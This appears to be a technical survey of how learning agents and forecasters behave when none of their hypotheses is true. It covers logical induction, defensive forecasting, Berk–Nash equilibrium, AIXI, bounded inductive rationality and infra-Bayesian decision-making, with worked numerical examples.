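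No program can name, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the price will be within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is provable. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while checking the price after the named days for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is unprovable, its limiting price is below a dollar, so one of the checks would eventually fail. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

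The construction also suggests that learning will be slow in practice. The thousandth trader on the list starts with a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. Even if its strategy is excellent, it must multiply its money enormously before it noticeably affects the prices.

All the guarantees are relative to the chosen class of traders. If a pattern takes exponential time to spot, the prices may never reflect it. Using only traders whose running time grows in proportion to n would reduce the computation the market needs but weaken its guarantees. A larger class would do the opposite.

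Some limits apply to any computable method. If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove this, a logical inductor will always assign a positive probability to the program halting, although it learns not to expect this within any computable number of steps. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can become certain of every general statement whose instances are all true while also leaving unproved statements open and maintaining even weak consistency.

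*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies a related conflict for a single, fixed set of probabilities. If the probabilities assign 1 to every truth of arithmetic, they can't even be defined in the language of arithmetic. Basing them on what is provable makes them definable, but still not computable. A logical inductor avoids this problem because a program can compute each day's prices, even though no program can compute their limits.

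Logical induction also doesn't explain how people invent good theories. The algorithm finds new ideas only by working through a list of all possible traders. A trader that joins late can't profit from earlier bets, much like the newcomers in Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking method. It can still use old data to choose its future bets, which Garrabrant and colleagues see as a weak solution to the problem of old evidence.

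The logical induction algorithm is not intended for practical use. It spreads its computation over all sentences and can't concentrate on one that matters for a decision. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also call its way of updating beliefs "not very transparent". The logical induction criterion covers only beliefs, though a related criterion covers choices.

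### Defensive forecasting

The idea of choosing forecasts that a bettor can't exploit is older than logical induction. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can get around Oakes's result by choosing forecasts partly at random. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed *defensive forecasting*, which needs no randomness if the tests of the forecasts are continuous. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains the method and derives error bounds for it.

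The forecaster first chooses some numerical features of a forecast and its circumstances. These determine which errors it will try to avoid. Before each new event, it then does the following:

1. For every past forecast, it records the error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast.
2. For a candidate forecast p, it adds up the past errors, giving each a weight that depends on how similar the features of p are to those of the past forecast. Call the sum S(p).
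3. If S(1) is at least zero, it forecasts 1. If not, and S(0) is at most zero, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it finds a p between 0 and 1 at which S(p) is zero.

One can think of S(p) as the number of tickets a bettor would buy at price p if they expected past errors to continue. The forecaster chooses a price at which this bettor either doesn't trade or can't profit. In the third case, S must cross zero somewhere because it is continuous, so finding the price doesn't require Brouwer's theorem.

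Suppose a forecaster has given a probability of 0.9 twice, and the event didn't happen either time. It has also given 0.1 three times, and the event happened each time. The errors are −0.9 twice and +0.9 three times. If a past forecast q has weight 1 + pq, the weighted sum of the errors is S(p) = 0.9 − 1.35p. This is zero at p = 2/3, where the weighted negative errors from the high forecasts cancel the weighted positive errors from the low ones.

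After T forecasts, the average error weighted by any one of the features is at most M/√T, where M is the largest possible size of the list of features. If M is 1, the bound is 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. Computing each forecast takes time roughly proportional to the number of features.

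A forecaster can pass such tests without being useful. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, a forecaster can pass using Perdomo and Recht's method, which forecasts 0 at first and then always repeats the last outcome. After T events, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But if the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, every forecast is certain and wrong even though the averages match exactly after every second event, and a bettor who noticed the alternation could win every time.

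Logical induction would eventually rule out this failure, because an efficient trader can exploit the alternation. It covers every test a fast program could apply and allows for answers that arrive after long and unknown delays. Defensive forecasting covers only the tests the forecaster chose at the start, and the forecaster must learn each outcome before making the next forecast. But it gives a definite bound on the error after a given number of forecasts.

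## When the agent's actions shape its evidence

A shop trying to learn how demand depends on price sees sales only at the prices it charges, whereas someone forecasting coin flips sees the same flips whatever they forecast. If all the shop's hypotheses about demand are wrong, one may fit best at low prices and another at high prices. The shop's prices then affect which hypothesis it comes to believe, and this belief affects the prices it charges next.

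Berk's theorem identifies which hypotheses a Bayesian settles on when the data come from a fixed process. When an agent's actions affect the data, the best hypothesis depends on those actions, which in turn depend on what the agent believes.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, solve for actions and beliefs together. For a single agent, let σ(a) be the share of periods in which the agent takes action a. Let K(h, a) be the KL divergence of hypothesis h from the real distribution of outcomes when the agent takes that action. The average divergence of h is

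K(h) = Σ σ(a) K(h, a)

The shares form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action with a positive share maximises the agent's expected payoff under that belief.
- The belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the smallest average divergence.

Frequent actions count for more because they produce more of the data. An action the agent never takes has no weight, so the agent can be badly wrong about its consequences. In a multiplayer game, each player must meet both conditions given how the others play. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one such equilibrium, under mild conditions on the players' hypotheses. If the hypotheses include the truth and the data can identify it, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

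### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

In one of their examples, a monopolist with no costs can charge $2 or $10. It sells an average of 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, so its average revenue is $68 or $20. The monopolist doesn't know these averages. It believes sales equal a − b × price, plus normal noise, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, values the monopolist considers impossible.

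The table shows the best-fitting hypothesis for different shares of periods at $10, and the revenue it predicts.

| Share of periods at $10 | Best-fitting a and b | Predicted revenue at $2 | Predicted revenue at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 3 | $68.00 | $100.00 |
| 1% | 40 and 3.16 | $67.35 | $83.87 |
| 1/36 | 40 and 3.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| 5% | 40 and 3.45 | $66.18 | $54.55 |
| 100% | several tie | $53.60 to $60.00 | $20.00 |

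If the monopolist always charged $2, it would come to believe that $10 was more profitable, and if it always charged $10, it would come to prefer $2. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is to charge $10 in one period out of 36, a mix that makes the two prices look equally profitable.

In this equilibrium, the monopolist expects to sell 6.67 units at $10 but sells only 2. It also slightly underestimates sales at $2, and the two errors cancel, so its average revenue is $66.67, as it expects. It would have to look at each price separately to notice that its model is wrong.

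The example follows work by the economist Yaw Nyarko, who showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model may keep changing its price forever. With a correct model, the price would settle at the most profitable level. The monopolist charges $2 until the fitted demand curve makes $10 look better, then charges $10 until poor sales make $2 look better again.

Although the price never settles, the share of periods at each price does. When the share of periods at $10 is below 1/36, the monopolist prefers $10, which raises the share. When it is above 1/36, the monopolist prefers $2, which lowers it. After t periods, one more period can change the share by at most 1/(t + 1), so the swings around 1/36 die out. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) prove in their survey of the field, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, that the share converges to 1/36 with probability 1.

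### Learning that makes decisions worse

Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed in 2018 that an overconfident person can make worse decisions by learning. In a simplified version from Esponda and Pouzo's survey, a worker's output is

(ability + effort) × θ + noise

where θ is the return to effort. Suppose that her ability is 1 and θ is 2, but she is certain that her ability is 4. If the cost of effort is half its square, her best effort equals θ, so she chooses whatever value she believes θ to have.

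She starts with the correct belief that θ is 2. For simplicity, suppose she keeps each effort level long enough to learn her average output, then adopts the value of θ that best explains it.

| Stage | Believed θ, and effort | Expected output | Actual average output | Output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 12.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Third | 0.80 | 3.84 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
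| Limit | 0.73 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.20 |

Because she never doubts her ability, she blames each disappointment on a low return to effort and works less. This lowers her output and makes her more pessimistic. In the limit, her output is exactly what she expects, so she can discover her mistake only by varying her effort.

In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper, an instructor praises students after good performances and criticises them after bad ones. The performances are pure chance, so students tend to do worse after praise and better after criticism. An instructor who doesn't allow for this concludes that criticism works, and ends up criticising some above-average performances too.

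Some wrong models do no harm. Suppose tax rates rise with income. A worker who believes tax is a constant share of income mistakes her average tax rate for the higher rate on her last dollar, and works too much. Another worker wrongly believes tax is a fixed sum plus a constant rate on every dollar. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, she still works exactly the right amount, because her best-fitting line has the right slope around the income she earns.

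### When behaviour settles

If an agent that maximises its immediate expected payoff eventually settles on one action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The reverse doesn't hold, since an agent may never reach a particular equilibrium or may leave it after a run of unusual data. In 2021, Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved when an action is stable for an agent with finitely many actions and possible outcomes. The action must be the only optimal choice under every belief over the hypotheses that fit best when the agent takes it. An agent that starts with a belief close enough to those hypotheses will then probably settle on the action. Jin narrows the possible limits further for a continuum of hypotheses.

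Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack showed in 2017 that a patient agent, who cares about the future, may keep changing its action where an impatient agent would settle on one, because the patient agent may keep seeing a benefit in experimenting.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track how often the agent takes each action instead of the actions themselves. Their method, which the survey applies to the monopolist, describes long-run behaviour even when actions never settle. In some of their examples, the frequencies never settle either.

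In a 2023 study of how beliefs converge, Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii gave an example in which a tiny error in a model can lead to a large error in beliefs. Suppose a person is unsure whether her ability is 0.2 or 0.4 and makes an effort at some task to find out. With effort a, her real chance of success is 0.30 + a × ability, but she thinks it is 0.29 + a × ability. The more certain she becomes of her ability, the less effort she makes.

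If her ability is really 0.2, an effort of 0.05 succeeds 31 per cent of the time. Her model predicts 30 per cent for an ability of 0.2 and 31 per cent for 0.4, so the false hypothesis fits better. This is also true at any lower effort. Whenever she is nearly certain of the truth, her effort falls and the evidence pushes her away again. She ends up certain that her ability is 0.4. Shrinking the error in the first number doesn't help, because the same thing then happens at a lower effort.

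The survey concludes that these approaches complement one another. Tracking actions requires finitely many actions, tracking frequencies can be difficult when there are many actions or parameters, and tracking beliefs often requires finitely many hypotheses.

All these results concern an agent that faces the same decision in every period. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the equilibrium to agents whose actions change their future circumstances. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when jobs are scarce. She becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. In such problems, experimenting can have a negative value, which is impossible when the agent faces the same decision every time.

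### Learning from payoffs instead of likelihoods

Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, argue that an agent that wants high payoffs should learn from payoffs. In their example, a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and a player earns a dollar for each correct guess. The player considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.45 and 0.9. Because 0.45 has the lower KL divergence from the truth (0.127, against 0.154 for 0.9), a Bayesian player becomes certain of it, always guesses tails and earns an average of 30 cents per flip. A player who believed 0.9 would always guess heads and earn an average of 70 cents.

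Their *generalised Bayes' rule* pairs each hypothesis with the action it recommends. For the coin, the weight of a pair is proportional to

prior × e^(total payoff that the action would have earned)

This is a Gibbs posterior in which the loss is the negative of the payoff. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, it gives odds of e⁴⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the 0.9 hypothesis, whereas Bayes' rule gives odds of more than 200 billion to 1 in favour of the 0.45 hypothesis.

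The rule leads to what Massari and Newton call a *misspecified Nash equilibrium*. Each player takes the action with the highest real payoff, given what the others do, among the actions that are optimal under some hypothesis in the class. The player holds a hypothesis under which that action is optimal. In this equilibrium, the monopolist always charges $2 and earns an average of $68 per period, compared with $66.67 in the Berk–Nash equilibrium. The monopolist can hold any hypothesis under which $2 is the optimal price, no matter how badly it fits the data.

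Massari and Newton add that if people with higher payoffs have more descendants, players whose rule earns higher payoffs can invade a population of Bayesians. Their argument resembles Massari's later result that under-reacting traders can drive Bayesians out of a market. Fudenberg and Lanzani also study competition between wrong models in *Which Misspecifications Persist?* (2023), and find that a better-fitting model can lead to lower payoffs. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) considers strategic settings, where the payoff from a wrong model also depends on how others play.

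The generalised rule has two drawbacks. To use it, the agent must know what its other actions would have earned. The player who guesses tails can see that heads would have won, but a monopolist that charges $2 can't see how much it would have sold at $10. If it assumed it would make the same 34 sales at $10, it would estimate its revenue at $340 instead of the real $20. So it would have to keep trying both prices.

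The resulting beliefs may also be useless for other decisions. Suppose someone offers the coin player an 80-cent ticket that pays a dollar on heads. A player who has learned the 0.9 hypothesis buys the ticket and loses 10 cents on average, while the Bayesian turns it down.

### Becoming more cautious when models fail

In Berk–Nash equilibrium, the analyst suspects that the players' models are wrong but the players don't, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that updates by Bayes' rule but worries that all its hypotheses are false. The agent gives action a the value

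Σ w(h) × min over p of [expected payoff of a under p + D(p, h)/λ]

Here w(h) is the posterior probability of hypothesis h, p is any distribution of outcomes, and D(p, h) is the KL divergence of h from p. For each hypothesis, the agent looks for a nearby distribution under which the action would do badly. The second term stops it from considering distributions too far from h. λ measures the agent's concern. When λ is close to zero, the agent maximises expected payoff, and when λ is large, it prepares for much worse cases.

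The agent's concern depends on how well its hypotheses have explained the past t observations:

λ = LLR / (c × t)

LLR, the log likelihood ratio, measures how much better the best distribution in a much wider set fits the data than the agent's best hypothesis does. The constant c sets how poor a fit the agent tolerates.

Lanzani gives an example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent wins 1 for a correct bet, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it doesn't bet. It considers two possible probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent settles on 0.4 and bets on tails, expecting to gain 0.2 per flip but losing 0.2 on average.

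The KL divergence of the 0.4 hypothesis is 0.081, so with c = 0.1 the concern λ approaches 0.81. The agent then judges a bet on tails as if heads came up 77 per cent of the time. With the penalty term included, the bet is worth −0.19, so the agent declines it. If c were above 0.2, the agent would still bet on tails and lose.

Lanzani proves that for many decision problems, some value of c keeps the agent's long-run average payoff from falling more than slightly below what it could have guaranteed itself. If one of the agent's hypotheses is close enough to the truth, the payoff is also at most slightly below that of the best action. The proof requires one hypothesis to fit best whatever the agent does, which rules out cases like the monopolist's. The right c also depends on the problem, and the agent may not know it in advance.

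The agent's long-run behavior depends on how it adjusts its concern that its hypotheses are wrong. If they are wrong about the results of the action it settles on, the log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to time.

| Rule for λ | Long-run value of λ | How the agent chooses, if it settles on one action |
|---|---|---|
| LLR / t² | zero | maximises expected payoff (Berk–Nash equilibrium) |
| LLR / (c × t) | divergence of the best hypothesis, divided by c | allows for distributions near the best hypotheses |
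| LLR / √t | infinite | picks the action with the best worst case |

With the middle rule, the agent may also cycle between cautious and bolder actions. Its models may fit the results of cautious actions well, so its concern fades and it takes a bolder action. If the models then predict badly, it becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain cycles in monetary policy.

Caution also reduces the mistake of the worker who confuses average and marginal tax rates, because she works less when she doesn't fully trust her estimate of what she will keep. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40 per cent of people had beliefs that fitted this confusion, but 20 per cent fewer acted on them. But caution can make other mistakes worse, including those of people who ignore correlations.

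It also wouldn't help the overconfident worker in the long run. At the effort level she settles on, her model predicts her output perfectly, so her concern fades to zero and she keeps working too little.

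## Choosing actions when no hypothesis is true

Suppose an agent can bet on a coin flip or decline in every round. A correct bet wins $2, and a wrong bet loses $1. An opponent hears the bet and then secretly makes the coin land the other way. The agent assumes the coin has some fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over all biases.

| Round | Forecast of heads | Bet | Expected gain | Coin lands | Actual result |
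|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | $0.50 | tails | −$1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | $1.00 | heads | −$1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | $0.50 | tails | −$1 |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | $0.80 | heads | −$1 |

After 1,000 rounds, the agent has lost $1,000 and is about 95 per cent sure that the bias is within 0.031 of 1/2. It keeps betting because, at any bias, one of the two bets has an expected gain of at least 50 cents. Its forecasts still satisfy the usual bound on log loss, since no single bias would have given much better forecasts. The agent goes wrong because it has no hypothesis in which the coin depends on the bet.

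The agent could add the hypothesis that it always loses, and would then soon stop betting. But the opponent might follow a subtler rule, for example by simulating the agent's reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that hasn't been built yet, when the builders will look at the map and build the road to prove it wrong. An agent that is part of its world is too small to hold a complete model of that world. If others in the world predict the agent, the correct model also depends on what the agent believes.

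### AIXI and the actions it does not take

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every program that could turn its actions into the observations and rewards it receives. It gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It would soon learn that the rigged coin makes its bets lose, because a program for that rule is very short and so starts with a relatively high weight.

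The usual bound on log loss holds for AIXI against any computable predictor, but it only covers what happens after the actions AIXI takes. To choose well, it also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it rejects, and no observation tests those. Demski and Garrabrant describe two results about its actions, both of which assume realizability:

- If environments really occur with the probabilities in AIXI's prior, AIXI has the highest possible expected reward. This is true almost by definition.
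- A version that uses *Thompson sampling* eventually does about as well as an agent that knows the environment, provided that the environment behaves like a program with a source of random bits. Such an agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

No program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so AIXI's hypotheses include neither worlds that contain another AIXI nor its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They test it in a very simple environment, where each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the variant never becomes permanently confident of this rule.

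These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the variant would ever produce one itself. Part of the problem is that the variant's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 lets the variant learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this result extends to random environments, but leave the question open.

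### Players who can imagine one another

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players chose by a deterministic rule and could predict each other, the loser would always want to switch. A prior that contains the other player's strategy therefore has to allow for random choices.

The reflective oracle that Wyeth and colleagues use to solve the grain-of-truth problem provides this randomness. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. The oracle must therefore return yes half the time, which makes the program equally likely to output heads or tails.

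Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein first built a large class of strategies this way in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues filled gaps in the proofs and obtained two results about how such players behave:

- If the players know the game and play it repeatedly, ordinary Bayesians eventually play much as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing each side about half the time.
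- If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, they can use Thompson sampling. The probability that a player's strategy is close to the best response then tends to 1.

These results are consistent with Nachbar's theorem that in many games no class of strategies can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once, because the new class violates one of them. That condition requires every strategy that randomises to have a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the randomising strategy has at least some fixed chance of taking. The new class contains a strategy that does the opposite of the t-th program in round t, so every deterministic strategy in the class eventually differs from it.

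*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same kind of oracle for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about others. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an agent. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent defects if it treats the two moves as independent. If it predicts both moves together, it cooperates, because it expects its copy to make the same move.

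Agents can therefore include one another in their priors without contradiction. But the construction assumes that they all consult the same oracle and have unlimited computing power. An agent that is smaller than its world needs a standard for good choices that doesn't require a complete and true hypothesis.

### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose an agent that doesn't need to model its world at all. In each round it chooses one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

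- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. Over these tests, the total reward must fall further and further behind the total promised, without limit.

A hypothesis that keeps its promises can therefore promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely many times.

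Suppose each round offers a sure amount x, which varies, or a ticket that pays 1 if a certain remote binary digit of π is 1. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, the two conditions lead it to sensible choices:

1. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least x from some round onwards.
2. Another recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. The ticket pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis does better than it promises in a long series of tests. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and so on.
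3. In the long run, the estimate is therefore at least the larger of x and 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the sure amount when x is above 1/2 and the ticket when x is below 1/2, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

In a second example, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program refuses it and 0 if the program accepts it. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know in advance what it would choose. If it knew it would refuse the second option, that option would be worth 1 and it should accept, but if it knew it would accept, the option would be worth 0 and it should refuse. No such agent can both choose deterministically and follow Bayesian decision theory.

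A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the sure 0.5. The hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average, and the other offer pays nothing whenever the agent accepts it. That offer would have paid 1 each time the agent refused it, but Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this comparison by defining rewards only for the options the agent takes. An agent could keep its regret low by choosing at random, but they argue that minimising regret can mean earning less.

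### An auction among hypotheses

The algorithm that meets both conditions works by auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance whose total grows without limit over time, but the average amount paid out per round shrinks to zero.

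A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid must be short of money, so it must have spent its growing allowance on promises it failed to keep, as coverage requires. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, so the average overestimate per round tends to zero or below.

The algorithm needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit can't itself run within that limit. Like AIXI, the agent lies outside its own class, but its guarantees don't depend on being inside:

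- If the agent can quickly identify an option that always pays at least some easily computed amount, its long-run average reward is at least that amount.
- If an option's payoffs are random, or the agent can't distinguish them from random ones, its long-run average reward is at least the option's average payoff.

Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But they can also settle close to any other outcome in which each gets more than it could guarantee alone, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation.

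These guarantees cover only long-run averages, not how long learning takes. The agent also seeks only the highest reward in the current round, so it would ignore an option that gives less reward now but leads to better choices later. Testing hypotheses can be dangerous too. If a hypothesis predicts a large reward for pulling a lever that in fact ends all future rewards, the agent may have to pull it, and would still satisfy both conditions afterwards.

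### Hypotheses that leave something open

The coin from the earlier example always lands heads on even-numbered flips and is unpredictable on odd ones. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, allows a hypothesis to leave the odd flips unspecified. Such a hypothesis, called an *incomplete model*, is a convex set of probability distributions. For this coin, the set contains every distribution under which the even flips are certain to land heads. The model is true if the real process is in the set, so an agent can have a true hypothesis even if it cannot describe the process completely.

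Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability 1 on every model in the list that is true. Several can be true at once. An incomplete model can include some facts about a sensor without describing what it measures. For example, if a sensor with three possible readings gives a random one 30 per cent of the time, each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1, and a model can include only that bound. The proof adapts the market used in logical induction, giving each model gamblers who would profit if the model were true and the prices violated it.

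An agent that acts on an incomplete model must decide how to treat what the model leaves open. It could average over the possibilities the model allows. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy objected that it is unclear how to do this when the space of possibilities has infinitely many dimensions. Averaging can also lose the agent money. Suppose the agent in the rigged-coin game accepts that the coin may land either way, whatever it bets, and averages by giving heads and tails equal probability. It then expects to gain 50 cents from every bet, but keeps losing.

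In *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the agent instead values each option at its lowest expected payoff over the set and picks the option with the highest value. In the rigged-coin game, either bet is worth −$1 and declining is worth $0, so the agent declines.

### Updating a set of distributions

Updating a set of distributions by applying Bayes' rule to each one can make the agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a light turns either red or green. If it turns red, the agent gets $1. If it turns green, the agent chooses between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The agent's hypothesis consists of two distributions and all mixtures of them.

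| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green, then heads | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Green, then tails | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff of planning to take the ticket | $0.60 | $0.50 |
| Expected payoff of planning to take the 40 cents | $0.70 | $0.40 |

Before the light comes on, the agent plans to take the ticket, because the worst case is 50 cents with the ticket and 40 cents without it. If the light turns green and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the probability of heads under A becomes 0.2. The ticket's worst case is now 20 cents, so the agent takes the 40 cents instead.

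The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by also recording what the agent expected from the outcomes that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule. For each distribution μ, the agent keeps a scale λ, initially 1, and an offset b, initially 0. When it observes an event L, it makes two changes:

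- It removes the outcomes outside L from μ, without rescaling the remaining probabilities.
- It adds to b the sum of λ × probability × payoff over the removed outcomes.

The agent then adjusts the whole set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has a worst-case value of 0, and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. In the example, this last step changes nothing. After a green light, the offset is $0.50 for A and zero for B. The ticket is worth $0.50 + $0.10 = $0.60 under A and $0.50 under B. The 40 cents are worth $0.50 + 0.5 × $0.40 = $0.70 under A and $0.40 under B. These are the same values as before, so the agent keeps to its plan.

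If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to ordinary updating. If it contains several, the agent's choice after a green light depends on the payoff it would have received after a red one. Some people would consider that payoff irrelevant once the light is green.

### What the worst case guarantees

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study how quickly such an agent can learn. They give each hypothesis a *maximin value*, the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if the hypothesis were true. Regret is the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of that value multiplied by the number of rounds. In each round, the environment may choose any distribution that the hypothesis allows and base its choice on the agent's past behaviour.

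If several hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret must do nearly as well as the best guarantee any of them gives. So adding the hypothesis that anything may happen doesn't make the agent cautious forever, as long as its hypothesis class also contains a true hypothesis that gives a better guarantee.

Their method also uses a market to make forecasts. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and an extra "pessimistic" bettor profits when the market's reward forecasts are too high. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the forecasts' total squared distance from any true hypothesis stays below 12.2, regardless of the number of rounds. The agent uses these forecasts to choose actions that either earn a good reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart.

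In one application, the agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible actions. The environment may draw each next state and reward from any distribution in a set. The regret bound grows roughly in proportion to H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. In another application, Appel and Kosoy improve on a result from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). If Z numbers specify a hypothesis, their bound grows with Z instead of Z². Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its dependence on T.

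### The cost of caution

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems. In one test, it chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change in every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4.

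The agent would keep choosing the second machine even if the first paid out 70 per cent of the time for years and the second only 40 per cent. Under its hypothesis, the first machine's chance of paying out could drop to 30 per cent as soon as the agent switched to it. To learn from the machine's record, the agent would need another hypothesis, such as one that says the probabilities are fixed. If its only true hypothesis allowed anything to happen after any action, every option would have the same worst case and the agent would have no reason to prefer one.

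Another test has two machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case, while each Bayesian agent starts by assigning it a probability of either 1 or 99 per cent.

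| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat the Bayesian only when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong. Based on the regrets, each play of a trapped machine adds about 9.6 to the regret on average, while avoiding the better machine in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian who gave risky worlds a probability of 5 per cent would therefore also have had reason to avoid the better machine. Judging by its regret, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse machine almost every time in the mostly safe worlds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and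 that they have not yet extended the method to large problems.

### Three agents and a rigged coin

In the rigged-coin game, the Bayesian needs a hypothesis in its class that describes how the opponent behaves. The other two agents need much less. The boundedly rational inductive agent's class must contain advice that yields the promised reward, and the infra-Bayesian's must contain a true statement about what the coin can do. The table assumes that the infra-Bayesian uses a learning method with low regret on its class.

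| | Bayesian | Boundedly rational inductive agent | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the class must contain to stop the losses | The opponent's rule | "Decline, and expect $0" | "The coin may land either way, whatever the bet" |
| What the agent then achieves | Learns the rule and stops betting | Average loss per round tends to zero | Average loss per round tends to zero, with a bound on how fast |
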